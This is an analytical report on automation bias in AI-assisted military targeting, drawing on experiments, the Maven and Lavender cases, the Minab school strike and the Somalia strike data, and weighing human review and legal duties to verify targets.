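Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

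Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran one of the largest experiments on both. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds in each of ten rounds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

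In most rounds, participants received advice after giving their answer and were told that it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They were also told that the adviser either had undergone extensive testing and training or was still going through it. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, where it peaked, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a "beginner's bubble", in which people know enough to trust the technology but too little to see its limits. People who were better at the task also switched less often. Those who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more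 than 25% for those who got none right. Harder rounds raised the rate by about three and a half percentage points.

Switching was not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser described as well tested. The study is therefore better evidence about when people rely on advice than about how often reliance does harm.

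*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports results from the same task, which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, completed in May 2025. It compares them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to determine the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians did so in 9.0%.

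Those percentages count all the trials in the analysis, including those with correct advice. For trials with wrong advice, the estimated chance of following it, from a statistical model, was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These figures include people whose first answer was wrong and whom the advice could not mislead, so the rate among those whose first answer was right must be higher.

The cadets' advantage remained after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. Military training may explain it, but the cadets also volunteered, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were more familiar. Their practice scores were much higher too, at 77% against 52%, which is a reason to treat the adjustment with some caution.

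The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but whether it was a machine or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. The habit is good if the description is true, but if a vendor exaggerates its testing, the same habit will lead careful officers to accept more of the system's mistakes.

Neither experiment reproduces a targeting cell. The participants faced no consequences and saw ten cases instead of hundreds, and the design could not measure failures to act when the machine gave no warning. Participants also committed to an answer before seeing any advice. A Maven analyst sees the yellow box first and never forms a separate opinion, which may make it easier to go along with the model. The figures of 8% and 18% should not be used to predict how many errors a real team would approve.

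More accurate software can make reviewers less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose reviewers become less careful with the improved model and reject only 40% of its 50 false flags instead of 80%. Precision after review would be 74% instead of 90%. That is still far above the 46% they reached with the original model, but a test of the model alone would overstate the gain.

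According to research summarised by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective remedies for misplaced trust make users think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make the problem worse. In targeting, a system could hide the model's label until the analyst has recorded a judgement. Supervisors could also insert known errors into practice sessions throughout the year and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed.

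### Why an optimised plan is harder to review

An analyst who doubts a label can check it against the image. A reviewer can't check a single pairing in an optimised plan this way, because the case for each pairing depends on all the others. In the earlier example, the best plan sent interceptor X at the missile worth 9, although X had a better chance against the missile worth 10. A reviewer who saw only that pairing might think it was a mistake and move X to the more valuable missile. The plan's expected gain would then fall from 15.2 to at most 9.9, because interceptor Y is almost useless against the missile worth 9.

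Reviewers who check one row at a time can also miss the risk of the whole plan, because small risks add up over many strikes. The software should therefore show the expected number of wrong identifications and the expected civilian harm for the whole plan.

Rejecting one strike can change others. Suppose a reviewer has approved 30 of 40 pairings of weapon and target, then rejects the 31st because the supposed launcher is a crane lorry. That frees an aircraft, so the optimiser may move it to another target and reassign several more weapons. Some of the 30 approvals could then be for attacks no longer in the plan. A different weapon may cause more harm at the same target, so the software should cancel approval for every pairing that changed and send the new pairings back to the reviewer.

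A reviewer who sees only the recommended plan, and not the rejected options, can't tell how much refusing a strike would reduce the plan's military value. Suppose the recommended plan scores 100 and includes a strike on a target whose identification is doubtful. If the best plan without that strike scores 99.5, refusing the strike loses almost no military value. If it scores 70, the strike is important to the plan, which is a reason to gather more evidence before deciding but doesn't make the identification any more certain. An exact solver can often find the best plan without the strike in seconds.

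The reviewer should also see different kinds of alternatives, including waiting, using another weapon and doing nothing. Three options for attacking the same building at slightly different times don't give the reviewer much choice. Even a good set of alternatives comes from the same inputs as the recommendation, so if the software has identified the wrong target, every attack it proposes may be on that target.

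### The allegations about Lavender and Gospel

The most serious public allegations about hurried review concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said staff relied on the list even though they knew about 10% of its identifications were wrong. They also said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

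Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and the figures of 10% and 20 seconds do not apply to it. In an earlier report by the same outlets, from November 2023, a source said that a person looked over Gospel's targets before each attack but did not need to spend much time on them.

The Israeli military denies the central claims. It says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that the military does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It says analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. The military acknowledges using Gospel but says people make the decisions.

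Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the account of decisions made within seconds was probably wrong. They say Lavender's use instead reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement. Outsiders can't settle the dispute. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* points out that without privileged access it is difficult to establish what part such software played in a particular use of force.

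If the figures are right, human review failed seriously. An error rate of 10% on a list of 37,000 would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, and at 20 seconds each, one person could approve the whole list in about 206 hours. Checking that the target is a man would remove women marked by mistake, but not men whom the software had confused with militants. Extra time would not help much if reviewers spent it repeating the same check.

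Under the later account, the problem would remain, but it would lie in the commanders' rules. If commanders accepted a list on which one identification in ten was wrong, a reviewer who followed their rules would approve misidentified people as targets without showing any automation bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures that tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants can cause harm even if no operator is biased. An investigator should therefore ask for the accepted error rate and the written instructions to reviewers, as well as the time spent on each case.

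### "Accept, accept, accept"

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who used Maven. He was sceptical of the software at first but came to trust it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little indication of why it had flagged them.

This is one man's experience, retold by a reporter, and he was accepting possible targets rather than ordering strikes. A high acceptance rate does not by itself show poor review. If 98 of every 100 flags are correct, a perfect reviewer will accept 98 of them. The quality of his review depends on whether he would have rejected the incorrect flags, which only a test with known errors could show. Still, his scepticism faded as he used the system and he could not see the reasons for the flags, and both are warning signs.

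According to Manson in the same report, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them. If 20 people each spent 12 hours a day only reviewing targets, they would have about 14 minutes per target at the lower rate and just under three minutes at the higher one. These are not measurements of actual review, since "process" may cover several kinds of work and a force could assign more people, but they show how quickly review time shrinks if output grows fivefold and staffing does not.

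Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in remarks quoted by Democracy Now! that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, while in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By those figures, working time per target fell more than a thousandfold. One person working 12 hours a day for two weeks would have about five minutes for each of 2,000 targets. The claim comes from the vendor and may cover only part of the planning. If it is accurate, an evaluator should ask which checks the earlier planners performed and who performs them now.

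Congress heard similar concerns on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

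Calculations of review time support their warning, but the hearing did not test any system. No listed witness represented the Pentagon or a supplier, and the commission examines human rights questions but cannot write legislation. Its members could usefully ask the Pentagon how many recommendations each reviewer handles per hour, what share reviewers reject, and what share of deliberately inserted errors they catch.

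### Patriot, Vincennes and modes of control

The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article on the war in Ukraine, sets out the usual terms for human involvement. With a human in the loop, the system applies force only after a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, it applies force without authorisation, but a person supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it applies force without authorisation or supervision.

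The two arrangements differ in practice when nobody responds in time. If the team can review only 800 of 1,000 recommendations an hour, the other 200 wait when people are in the loop but go ahead unexamined when people are on the loop. According to the article, operators in Ukraine can remain in the loop in name even after there are more targets than they can review. An operator who approves everything to clear a queue provides no more protection than one who supervises an automatic system and doesn't respond.

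During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Established practice also favoured the automated settings, so the people involved worked in an organisation that expected the machine to be right.

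The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in July 1988, when the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and substituted their own wrong judgement. "Identified" may be too strong, since Aegis supplied data that the crew had to interpret. Aegis recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship.

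The captain of the Vincennes authorised the shot, so human authorisation does not prevent a wrongful engagement if the people involved misread the evidence. More trust in the machine might have saved the airliner, but excessive trust contributed to the Patriot accidents, so a general instruction to trust the machine more, or less, would not have prevented both disasters. In both cases, the crews needed a quick way to check the aircraft's identity against another source, and enough time to use it.

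Automated air defence can justify less review than a planned strike because its task is narrower and delay is more dangerous. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* notes that such defences complete engagements without human intervention only within limits people set beforehand. Targeting software influences a much wider judgement about what to attack. The commentary argues that Western forces can't maintain their present model of oversight at machine speed, and that governments should agree now on which judgements must remain human. The agreement would need to set a minimum time and standard of evidence for each judgement, or reviewers could end up approving recommendations without assessing them.

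### Whether machines catch human errors

Supporters of these systems reply that people also make terrible mistakes without software. The Vincennes is a strong example, and Devitt and colleagues' analysis of civilian harm, described earlier, found that most incidents involved people missing or misinterpreting information. Software does not get tired, and it can check every strike against the no-strike list. A force that compares an automated system with an imaginary perfect reviewer may reject one that would save lives.

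The reply is right that machines can detect human errors, but people still have to act on the warning, and the aircraft experiments give mixed evidence on whether they do. Horowitz and Kahn found that participants with the lowest confidence in their own ability were more likely to switch from a wrong answer when an algorithm suggested a correction. Their accuracy rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

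Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, but these figures may overstate how often people reject correct advice. Kahn and colleagues describe the analysis as limited to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, yet it appears to include rounds in which the two agreed. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, which makes roughly 520 trials, and the analysis covers 516. Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the participant switched answers, so a cadet who was right from the start and stayed right may have counted as rejecting correct advice.

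A rough estimate from the totals is that the advice led the cadets to correct about 30 mistakes and make 20 new ones, while the civilians corrected about 80 and made 143. This assumes the advice was right in half the trials, as the random assignment implies. The same advice therefore seems to have helped the more skilled group slightly and harmed the less skilled one. More accurate advice would do more good, but a force can't assume that adding a machine check to human judgement will reduce errors.

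Warnings also have a base-rate problem. Suppose staff have approved 1,000 strikes, of which 20 are against the wrong target, and a checking program flags 80% of those 20 and 5% of the other 980. The program gives 16 correct warnings and 49 false ones. Staff who learn that about three in four warnings are false may start to dismiss them. If they act on only half of the correct warnings, they stop 8 of the 20 strikes against the wrong target.

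A force can prevent more wrongful strikes with the same program by having each warning block the strike until a second person has checked the warning against new evidence. If that check confirms every real error, it stops 16 of the 20 wrongful strikes and delays 49 sound ones. This procedure suits most planned strikes on buildings, but not air defence, where the delay could kill people.

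## Tracing a wrongful strike back through the system

Anyone investigating a wrongful strike needs to find out where the error began and which later checks failed to stop it. In the invented case, the wreckage shows that the weapon hit a crane lorry, but not whether the recognition model mislabelled the lorry or an analyst attached the radio intercept to the wrong vehicle. The investigator needs records from every stage to determine which happened.

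### The records and what they can prove

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source images, reports and database entries, with the date of each item and each edit | What evidence was in the system and how old it was | Whether better evidence existed elsewhere |
| Model version, label and score | Whether the model made the error, and with what confidence | Whether anyone relied on the score |
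| Threshold in force, and who set it | Whether a stricter setting would have dropped the detection | Whether the setting was reasonable |
| Optimiser's inputs, constraints and rejected alternatives | Whether the strike came from a wrong input or a faulty search, and how much value the plan would have lost without it | Whether the target values were sensible |
| What each reviewer saw and did, with times | Which evidence the reviewer had, and the longest time they can have spent on it | How carefully they considered it |
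| Changes made after the strike | Whether today's system still behaves as it did then, and whether anyone edited a record | Why someone made the change |

Investigators can use the times in a reviewer's log to show that a review was rushed, but not that it was careful, because the time a file was open is only an upper limit on how long the reviewer studied it. If the file was open for 15 seconds, the reviewer cannot have studied it for a minute. If it was open for ten minutes, the reviewer may have spent nine of them on the telephone.

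An investigator who has the stored inputs and the same software version can rerun the case and change one input at a time. If correcting the label to "crane lorry" removes the strike from the plan, the strike depended on the label. But suppose a rule also nominates any vehicle within 500 metres of an intercepted military radio. Correcting either the label or the intercept alone would then leave the strike in the plan, and an investigator who tried only single corrections might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Genetic algorithms, which use random numbers, and language models can also give different results on each run, so the original outputs have to be kept as well as the inputs.

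Routine updates can unintentionally destroy evidence of how the system contributed to a wrongful strike. If developers retrain a model every week and keep only the newest version, an investigator who arrives a month later will test a model that had no part in the strike. Several companies and agencies may hold parts of the record, so on the first day the investigator should order all of them to preserve it.

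It can be hard to establish even whether software took part in a strike. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets, according to Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm. Central Command later said it "did not know", Newswav reports. The strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* says the military conceded in late 2024 that two civilian deaths were "more likely than not". If the command kept no record of which targets the software had helped to find, an investigator could not examine the software's part in his death.

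### The Minab school, stage by stage

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, and its grounds. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times republished. It draws on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who spoke anonymously about its unreleased report. They described an accumulation of small failures and missed opportunities. Outsiders can check the satellite images of the site, but most of what follows about the military's procedures rests on unnamed sources.

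The two-storey school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, the elite branch of Iran's military. Commercial satellite images show walls and separate entrances that appear to have been complete by 2017, slightly later than the 2013 to 2016 range in the analysis cited earlier. The school operated openly, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

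In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets, and the note never reached commanders, according to *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, also from Bloomberg). At least two systems in which analysts comment on imagery have historically not been connected to the targeting database. An investigator who collected only the targeting pipeline's records would not have found the note.

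Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected its database entry, which still described a Guard naval facility. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office said it had "long-standing deficiencies". Its replacement, MARS, is in partial use but years behind schedule. Under Pentagon doctrine, MIDB is also the national database for no-strike lists, so anyone who checked the school against such a list may have been relying on the same faulty source.

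The age of the imagery may only partly explain the strike. The New York Times reported that targeting staff used imagery that was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The walls and play markings were already there by then. If the date is right and the image was clear, someone looking closely could have recognised the school. The failure would then lie partly in how people read the image, or in whether they looked at it at all, and a newer image might not have prevented it.

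**Entry into Maven.** Staff loaded the site, still under its old classification, into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets. The Guard's naval division was high on Central Command's list, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Officials said some personnel relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Relying on the absence of a warning is a form of automation bias.

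The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. This schedule left less time to settle the target list. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, which includes assessing how each one serves the operation's objectives. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. More time would have helped only if staff had used it to obtain other evidence.

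Nobody from Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was not mandatory, but it had become routine. Officials blamed its absence on staff cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning. Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams. Their staff fell by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team shrank from ten to one.

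Inviting the remaining team member into the planning would probably not have been enough, because at an assumed 30 minutes per target, one person would need 500 hours to check 1,000 targets. Ten people would need 50 hours each. These reviews include mapping the civilian surroundings, which seems the step most likely to have revealed a school that operated openly. But the officials said it was unclear whether a review would have raised questions, and earlier reviews of the building had failed to correct its entry.

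Under the doctrine, commanders are responsible for the decision to strike. They can also order target vetting, an optional step in which officials examine new images and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting before the first day of a campaign. Central Command did vet targets before the war, the Los Angeles Times reports, yet the school stayed on the list. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, so it has given no official account of who approved it or what evidence that person saw.

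### How many people died

Nobody has published a final death toll. The most detailed figure comes from the prosecutor in Minab, who in April counted 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Drop Site News, an investigative outlet that interviewed parents, teachers and rescuers, also gives a toll of at least 156, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

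Other death tolls range from just over 150 to nearly 200. Bloomberg's earlier report gives nearly 200 dead, including an estimated 120 children, while its later investigation gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and the UN human rights chief gave the same number in OHCHR's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026). The higher totals lack a breakdown like the prosecutor's, so 156 is the best-supported figure, though it too comes from a party to the war.

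### The competing explanations

The only detailed official findings made public are from the United Nations. On 17 September 2026 its Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a group of experts appointed under the Human Rights Council, reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. The mission called the school a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence of military use. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door.

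The mission also found that American forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that they had been reckless rather than just negligent because they were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. That conclusion goes further than the officials' account, in which the 2019 remark never reached commanders. Both could be true if commanders knew in general terms that their target data were old, but an investigator would need messages, briefings or vetting records to show what they knew about this building. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report is not legally binding.

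The accounts differ on why the site was a target. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described an old facility with an uncorrected label. Both accounts could be true if someone linked a report about the commander to a building already listed as a Guard facility. The difference matters for tracing the error because a report of a person's presence would have a different source, date and reviewer from a database entry about a building. The nomination record, which includes the reason for attack, could settle the question.

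The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's findings, and the government has offered no detailed account of its own. President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame, then said in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened. But WBOI reports that NPR confirmed a preliminary Pentagon review had found the United States responsible. Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon staff knew this within hours.

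Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said there was no evidence of this and that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, and added that users of such tools often come to expect things that the contracts do not promise. The denial fits the public evidence, but Palantir has a commercial interest in the answer. The denial also addresses whether the software malfunctioned, but a program can work as specified and still lack a check that its users believe it performs.

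After the strike, Palantir added such a check. According to one person familiar with the work, Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, and it has already caught some anomalies. The addition shows that the company could build the check within months, but it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective, since companies often improve products after an accident. Whether the check would have prevented the strike on the school depends on what it compares. If it examined only the database entry, it might have found no inconsistency, because the analyst's note was in a separate tool.

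A comparison with outside sources would have been more likely to catch the error. Targeting experts suggest checking each site automatically against public maps and sending any mismatch to a person, and the Pentagon began a similar effort in June. The work seems manageable. If such a check flagged 5% of 1,000 targets, and a person needed an hour for each, ten people could examine all 50 in five hours. Updating every record by hand takes much longer. When the military began updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea in 2017, the critical information alone took more than a year.

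RUSI describes the strike as a human error, which is probably right about the origin of the mistake, because people classified the site and failed to correct the entry. But calling it human error does little to explain how to prevent another such strike. The analyst who noticed the school did the job correctly, but the design of the systems kept the observation from the people who needed it.

OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that Maven's algorithmic recommendations contributed to the attack. The entry is labelled as AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views, so it should not count as separate evidence.

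### Which stages the evidence implicates

The public evidence points most strongly to poor upkeep of the database and the failure to pass on the analyst's remark. Satellite images show that the site had changed, and several unnamed sources say that its database entry had not. The evidence also points to flaws in the review before the strike, including the absence of the civilian-harm team and misplaced confidence in Maven. The decisions to compress the schedule and cut staff made it less likely that anyone would catch the error, but how much each contributed is unknown.

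No public evidence shows a fault in recognition or optimisation. The school's wrong label came from an old entry that people had made, and nobody has reported that a model labelled an image of it as a military building. If a commander gives priority to the Guard's naval facilities and the database lists a school as one of them, a program that works correctly will rank the school near the top. It is not publicly known how much of the ranking was done by software and how much by staff.

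This assessment could change if the Pentagon's logs show that a recognition model had processed a recent image of the site and someone ignored its output, or that the ranking relied on a faulty score. Running the site through Maven today would not reveal either failure, because Palantir has changed the software since the strike. An investigator would need the February version and its stored inputs.

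### The unreleased inquiry

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the inquiry in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general's findings went to Central Command for review in April. Cooper told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had also delayed a related review of the intelligence.

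In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that the report would not be published until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The elections passed without a known release. On 22 November, 72News, a Russian regional site relaying an article in The Atlantic, wrote that the causes of the strike had still not been stated. 72News is a weak source, but its account is consistent with the absence of any published findings.

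The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the committee the inquiry's final report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft has similar aims. But the 30 days would not begin until the Pentagon declared the inquiry finished, and it still calls the inquiry ongoing, although officials say it has been nearly complete for months. A fixed date would prevent an open-ended delay. The committee would also need the underlying logs, since a summary that blames "outdated intelligence" would not show which checks ran or who saw their results.

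Legislators have few other ways to find out. According to 72News, Hegseth ordered on 3 March that congressional visits to Central Command's region would get no support without his personal approval. The Pentagon turned down requests from Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, to see the command's forward headquarters in Qatar and from Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, to visit bases.

### Barisha and Kabul

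In Minab, people relied on an old record of a building, but in a strike in Syria in October 2019, the software seems to have detected something real. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was riding home with two friends. Shabibi (2026) writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the three men. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand, and both friends died.

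Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. The military had rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. After an NPR investigation, it opened a second review but never released the results. Shabibi's account combines Manson's reporting on the detection with what Barakat told NPR about the attack. The time and coordinates in the detection log could confirm that the detection and the attack involved the same vehicle.

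If they do, the recognition model correctly detected a vehicle, and an evaluator would record a true positive. The mistake would be in treating the vehicle as a threat, and no public information shows whether software or a person made that judgment. The detection may still have been necessary for the attack, because the observers had not noticed the vehicle. A model can therefore contribute to a wrongful strike without making an error. To judge the commander's decision, an investigator would need to know what the alert contained, whether anyone looked at the occupants, and how much time there was.

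People make the same error without a recognition model. In Kabul in August 2021, American personnel followed a car by drone for hours, mistook its driver, an aid worker, for an Islamic State attacker, and killed ten civilians. Watching him longer did not correct their first impression, because they interpreted his ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. After this strike, the Biden administration built up the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which Hegseth later cut.

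### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases cannot show whether software makes wrongful strikes more or less common. In work for Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026, Shabibi tries to address that question by looking at Somalia, where Maven arrived at the Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Shabibi compares the strikes that Airwars attributed to American forces in the two years before Maven's arrival with those in the two years after. The first three rows of the table follow the summary in *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, and the last row is calculated from them.

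| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Minimum civilian deaths rose more than threefold, and much of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19. The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, could be chance. About 9 of 64 strikes were harmful in the earlier period and 31 or slightly more of 153 in the later one, and gaps of that size are common in samples this small even when the underlying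 risk is the same.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could have increased the number of strikes or the harm from each one, so the comparison can't separate Maven's effect from theirs.

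Amnesty International had already offered an explanation that does not involve AI. According to The Intercept (2019), it concluded that looser rules of engagement had allowed mistakes and misidentification. Africa Command, which runs American operations in the region, rejected all of Amnesty's findings.

It is also unclear how much operators used Maven. Special operators in Somalia at first disconnected the software, so it probably played no part in some strikes in the "after" period. According to Manson's book, early Maven models were less than 30% accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of video from there.

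The military's own casualty figures would not make the comparison more reliable. After a strike near the town of El Buur on 1 April 2018, Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead, The Intercept (2019) reported. An evaluator who used the original figures would have counted the strike as a success. In the first half of 2019, the command's internal records listed seven reports of American and allied attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, but it acknowledged no civilian casualties for the whole year, according to The Intercept (2020). Airwars' counts also have limits because they depend on what local people and media report, and more reporting after 2017 could explain part of the rise.

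Shabibi accepts that drawing firm conclusions about AI's role is nearly impossible while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. If the Pentagon disclosed which of the 153 strikes used AI, researchers could compare strikes with and without it under the same rules, though they could detect only a large effect. If half the strikes used AI and about one in five overall harmed civilians, the rates of civilian harm in the two halves would have to differ by roughly 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Researchers could detect smaller effects by adding strikes from Iraq, Syria and the war with Iran, provided the military had recorded whether each strike used the software and what the software contributed.

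## Who is responsible for a wrongful strike

Responsibility for a wrongful strike depends on which legal rule applies. Tracing the strike to a mislabelled lorry or an old database entry may therefore not establish who is responsible. A state can owe compensation for a strike in which nobody committed a crime, and an officer can break military law without committing a war crime.

### The duty to verify a target

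Article 57 of Additional Protocol I applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, describes Article 57 as recognised customary law, which would bind them too.

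When Britain ratified the protocol, it defined "feasible" as practicable or practically possible given all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. According to the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross, people often disagree about which precautions are feasible, and the answer can depend on how important and urgent the target is. A crew facing an incoming missile may have time for only one radio call, while staff who prepare a target list months before a war can order new images of every site.

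To prove a breach, an accuser must show that the planners had the time and means to make a further check and did not make it, but does not have to prove intent. Software can make more checks feasible. If a program can compare 1,000 targets with public maps in a few minutes, a force that owns it will struggle to justify skipping the comparison. Lack of time is also a weak excuse if the force caused the hurry by choosing to approve 1,000 targets in an hour.

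Planners who used a learned model may argue in their defence that they reasonably relied on it. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* warns that relying solely on one system's output to judge whether an object is a military objective is unlikely to satisfy the duty. Whether some reliance was reasonable depends on how often the model is wrong in the conditions of the attack. If nobody measured that error rate, neither side can prove much, which usually helps the attacking force because the accuser has to prove the breach.

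An optimiser's log can make one kind of breach easier to prove. When attackers can choose between military objectives that offer a similar advantage, Article 57 requires them to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. If the chosen plan scored 100 and the log includes an alternative that scored 99.5 and would have endangered far fewer civilians, the log is evidence that a safer choice was available.

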